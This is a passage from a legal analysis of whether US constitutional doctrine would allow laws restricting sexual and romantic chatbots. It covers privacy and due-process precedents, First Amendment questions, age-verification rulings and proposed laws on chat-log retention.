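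Some of the court's judges later doubted these rulings. In 2016, a panel upheld a similar ban in Sandy Springs, Georgia, whose challengers included a woman with multiple sclerosis. Courthouse News quotes the panel as saying it sympathized with the challengers but had to follow precedent. The full court agreed to reconsider and asked the lawyers whether the 2004 decision was still good law after *Obergefell*. The city then repealed its ban, and the Eleventh Circuit dismissed the case as moot in *Flanigan's Enterprises, Inc. v. Sandy Springs, Georgia* (2017). The *Williams* decisions therefore still bind federal courts in Alabama, Florida and Georgia.

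#### Which reasoning fits a hosted chatbot

A chatbot provider takes part in every exchange, because its software writes each reply and its servers store the conversation, while a shop that sells a vibrator has no part in its use. In that respect, the Eleventh Circuit's description of commercial activity fits a hosted chatbot better than it fits a device. A state could also compare a sexual chatbot to a paid performer and point out that *Lawrence* excluded prostitution. That comparison is weaker, because laws against prostitution partly protect the person who sells sex, and a chatbot is not a person.

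The Fifth Circuit's reasoning better describes what a sales ban would do to chatbot users. The Eleventh Circuit stressed that the Alabama challengers already owned devices and could keep using them. Someone who uses a hosted chatbot has no copy of it, so a ban on offering the service would end its use at once. Some people could run an open model on their own computers, but that takes equipment and some technical skill.

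On due process alone, the Eleventh Circuit's approach would probably prevail at the Supreme Court today. *Dobbs* made history even more important than it was in *Glucksberg*, and the history of sexual chatbots is very short. But a chatbot conversation, unlike a vibrator, consists of words, so the best argument against a ban on intimate chatbots is likely to come from the First Amendment, which does not require a user to prove an unwritten right.

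Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's replies are protected speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son formed an attachment to one of its characters and killed himself. Judge Anne Conway, of the federal trial court in Orlando, was not prepared to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech. But she allowed the company to assert its users' First Amendment right to receive speech, much as the mail-order company in *Carey* asserted its customers' rights.

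### Laws on sexual and companion chatbots

The laws and bills of 2025 and 2026 mostly regulate providers, and most of them are about children.

| Measure | Status | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Operators must take reasonable steps to keep companion chatbots from showing known minors sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct |
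| California AB 1064 | Vetoed in October 2025 | Would have kept companion chatbots from children if certain harms, including sexually explicit interactions, were foreseeable |
| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act | In force since January 2026 | Bars intentionally developing or distributing an AI system that has sexual text conversations while imitating a child |
| GUARD Act, a federal bill | Introduced in October 2025 | Would bar AI companions for minors and require chatbot providers to check every user's age |
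| Tennessee SB 1493 | Introduced in December 2025 | As introduced, would have made it a felony to knowingly train an AI to act as a person's companion |

The Texas rule and the Tennessee bill are the only measures in the table that would restrict what adults can use. The Texas rule is narrow, but it is open to challenge under *Free Speech Coalition* because it covers text that involves no real child, even if the text is not obscene. Tennessee's bill does not appear to have become law as introduced. No court appears to have decided a constitutional challenge to any law aimed at sexual or romantic chatbots.

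#### What minors can claim

Minors have a much weaker claim to sexual conversations than adults do. In *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), the Supreme Court let states forbid selling minors sexual magazines that adults had a right to buy. *Stanley* and *Lawrence* do little to help minors, because *Stanley* concerned an adult at home and the Court expressly noted that *Lawrence* did not involve minors. A state can very probably forbid a chatbot to write erotica for a 14-year-old.

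Romantic conversation without sexual content is harder to restrict. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, holding that a state cannot create a new category of forbidden speech just because the audience is young. A chatbot that tells a teenager it loves them is not supplying sexual material, so a state would need another justification, such as evidence that the design of companion chatbots causes dependence or self-harm. A restriction would be much easier to justify if courts treated that design as a product feature instead of speech.

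The right in *Griswold* matters most to minors who want information about contraception. *Carey* struck down New York's ban on selling contraceptives to anyone under 16, although no opinion on that point had a majority. A law that made chatbots refuse every sexual topic with minors would stop them from telling a 15-year-old how to prevent pregnancy. That part of the law would be vulnerable, and a careful legislature would exempt health information.

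#### Age checks after Paxton

A provider can treat minors differently only if it knows which users are minors. Texas law requires a commercial website to verify that its visitors are adults if more than a third of its content is sexual material harmful to minors. Visitors can prove their age with government identification or certain transaction records. The adult-entertainment industry argued that the law deterred adults from viewing material they had a right to see.

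In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the law 6–3. Justice Thomas wrote that states' power to keep such material from children includes the power to require proof of age. He reasoned that adults have no First Amendment right to avoid age verification, so the burden on them was only incidental. The law therefore had to pass only intermediate scrutiny, which requires that a law serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

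Justice Kagan, dissenting with Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, would have applied strict scrutiny. She distinguished online age checks from showing a driver's license to a shop clerk, because a website's operator might sell the information, be hacked or be subpoenaed. That worry is greater for chatbots, whose logs contain what a person asked for and why, than for pornography sites, whose records may show which videos someone watched.

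*Paxton* clearly helps a state that wants age checks on a service devoted to sexual role-play. It helps less with age checks on a general chatbot, which writes its replies on demand and has no fixed library that could be one-third sexual material. The GUARD Act's requirement would cover people asking for tax advice as well as people asking for erotica. An adult could argue that *Paxton* allowed a burden on access to sexual material, not on every conversation with a chatbot. Congress could avoid most of that objection by requiring the check only when a user asks for sexual content.

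### Three possible laws

#### A ban on adult use

A state law that made it a crime for an adult to have a sexual or romantic conversation with a chatbot would almost certainly fail. It would be the closest counterpart to Connecticut's law, and like that law, it would punish private use instead of regulating sales. The state could enforce it only by reading people's intimate conversations, the modern equivalent of the bedroom searches that Justice Douglas found repulsive. After *Eisenstadt*, it would not matter if the user was single.

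Even the Eleventh Circuit's reasoning would not support a ban on intimate chatbot use. That court upheld Alabama's ban on selling sex toys partly because the law left private use alone. The couples in *Griswold* paid the clinic, and private conduct does not become public merely because someone paid for the means. The state therefore could not justify a ban by arguing that every hosted conversation is a commercial transaction.

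The ban would also punish people for the content of what they wrote and read. A court would strike it down on that basis, without relying on *Griswold*, unless the state limited the ban to obscenity. Even then, *Stanley* would protect a transcript kept at home. The state might still prosecute someone for ordering obscene material from a hosted service, since the Supreme Court has never extended *Stanley* to receiving it through interstate channels.

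A ban on chatbot use by minors would be easier to defend, at least for sexual conversations. But punishing minors would be an odd way to protect them, and *Ginsberg* concerned the punishment of a seller. A law aimed at a minor's private question about contraception would also have to be reconciled with *Carey*.

#### A ban on offering the service

A law against offering sexual or romantic chatbots to adults is a closer case. In Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, a provider could cite *Reliable Consultants* and argue that the ban burdens its users' private conduct. In Alabama, Florida and Georgia, courts would probably reject that argument under *Williams* and accept public morality as reason enough for the law. Courts elsewhere could follow either decision.

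A state today could also defend restrictions on stronger grounds than morality, citing suicides, dependence and the use of intimate data to keep people subscribed. *Lawrence* left room for laws that prevent injury. In *Reliable Consultants*, the Fifth Circuit faulted Texas for offering no rational connection between its ban on selling sex toys and the protection of children. A legislature that documented the harms of intimate chatbot use might win even under that decision.

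The First Amendment would be the provider's better defense. If chatbot replies are speech, a ban on sexual replies that are not obscene would face the same difficulty as the ban on indecent phone messages in *Sable*, where the Supreme Court thought less restrictive measures could keep children out. Age checks, which the Court upheld in *Paxton*, are an obvious alternative to a ban. A ban on obscene replies alone would probably survive under *Reidel*.

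The First Amendment claim is even stronger for a romantic chatbot that avoids sexual content, if courts regard its replies as speech. If courts instead share Judge Conway's initial reluctance to do so, a state could regulate companionship features much as it regulates other risky products. The provider would then have to rely on due process, and only the Fifth Circuit's reasoning would help much with that argument.

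Courts would very likely uphold a ban on sexual chatbots for minors. A ban on all companion chatbots for minors, like the one in the GUARD Act, is more doubtful because of *Brown*, but the state would have more evidence of harm than California had about video games.

#### A duty to identify users or keep their logs

The third law would leave intimate chatbots legal but require providers to verify each user's identity, keep the conversations for several years and make them available to investigators. Providers already hold this kind of information, but the law would take away the option they now have to delete chats, process them without keeping a copy or design a service that they cannot read.

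The Texas law upheld in *Paxton* does not go nearly as far as a retention law. It requires sites to verify only that a visitor is an adult, and it forbids the company that performs the check to retain identifying information. A retention law would instead tie a name to a record of sexual or romantic thoughts. It would also apply to people whose age nobody doubts, so protecting children could not justify it.

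Adults could rely on *NAACP v. Alabama* and, for conversations about contraception, on *Carey*, if they had evidence that the law kept people from discussing lawful but embarrassing subjects. The state would cite *Whalen* in response, where the Court upheld New York's database of named patients because of its safeguards.

The rules for access to chat logs would matter as much as the duty to keep them. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that let police inspect hotel guest registers on demand, because it gave hotels no chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. The hotels had not challenged the duty to keep the registers, so the case does not show that a duty to keep chat logs would be invalid. A chat log reveals far more than a guest's name and license plate, and after *Chatrie* the user has a good claim that police need a warrant to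 read it.

Minors could object to a retention law on the same grounds as adults, perhaps with more force. An age check protects children by keeping sexual material from them, but a stored record of a 13-year-old's questions about sex exposes that child to hackers, parents and prosecutors. A state that wants to protect minors therefore has good reason to require providers to delete those records quickly.
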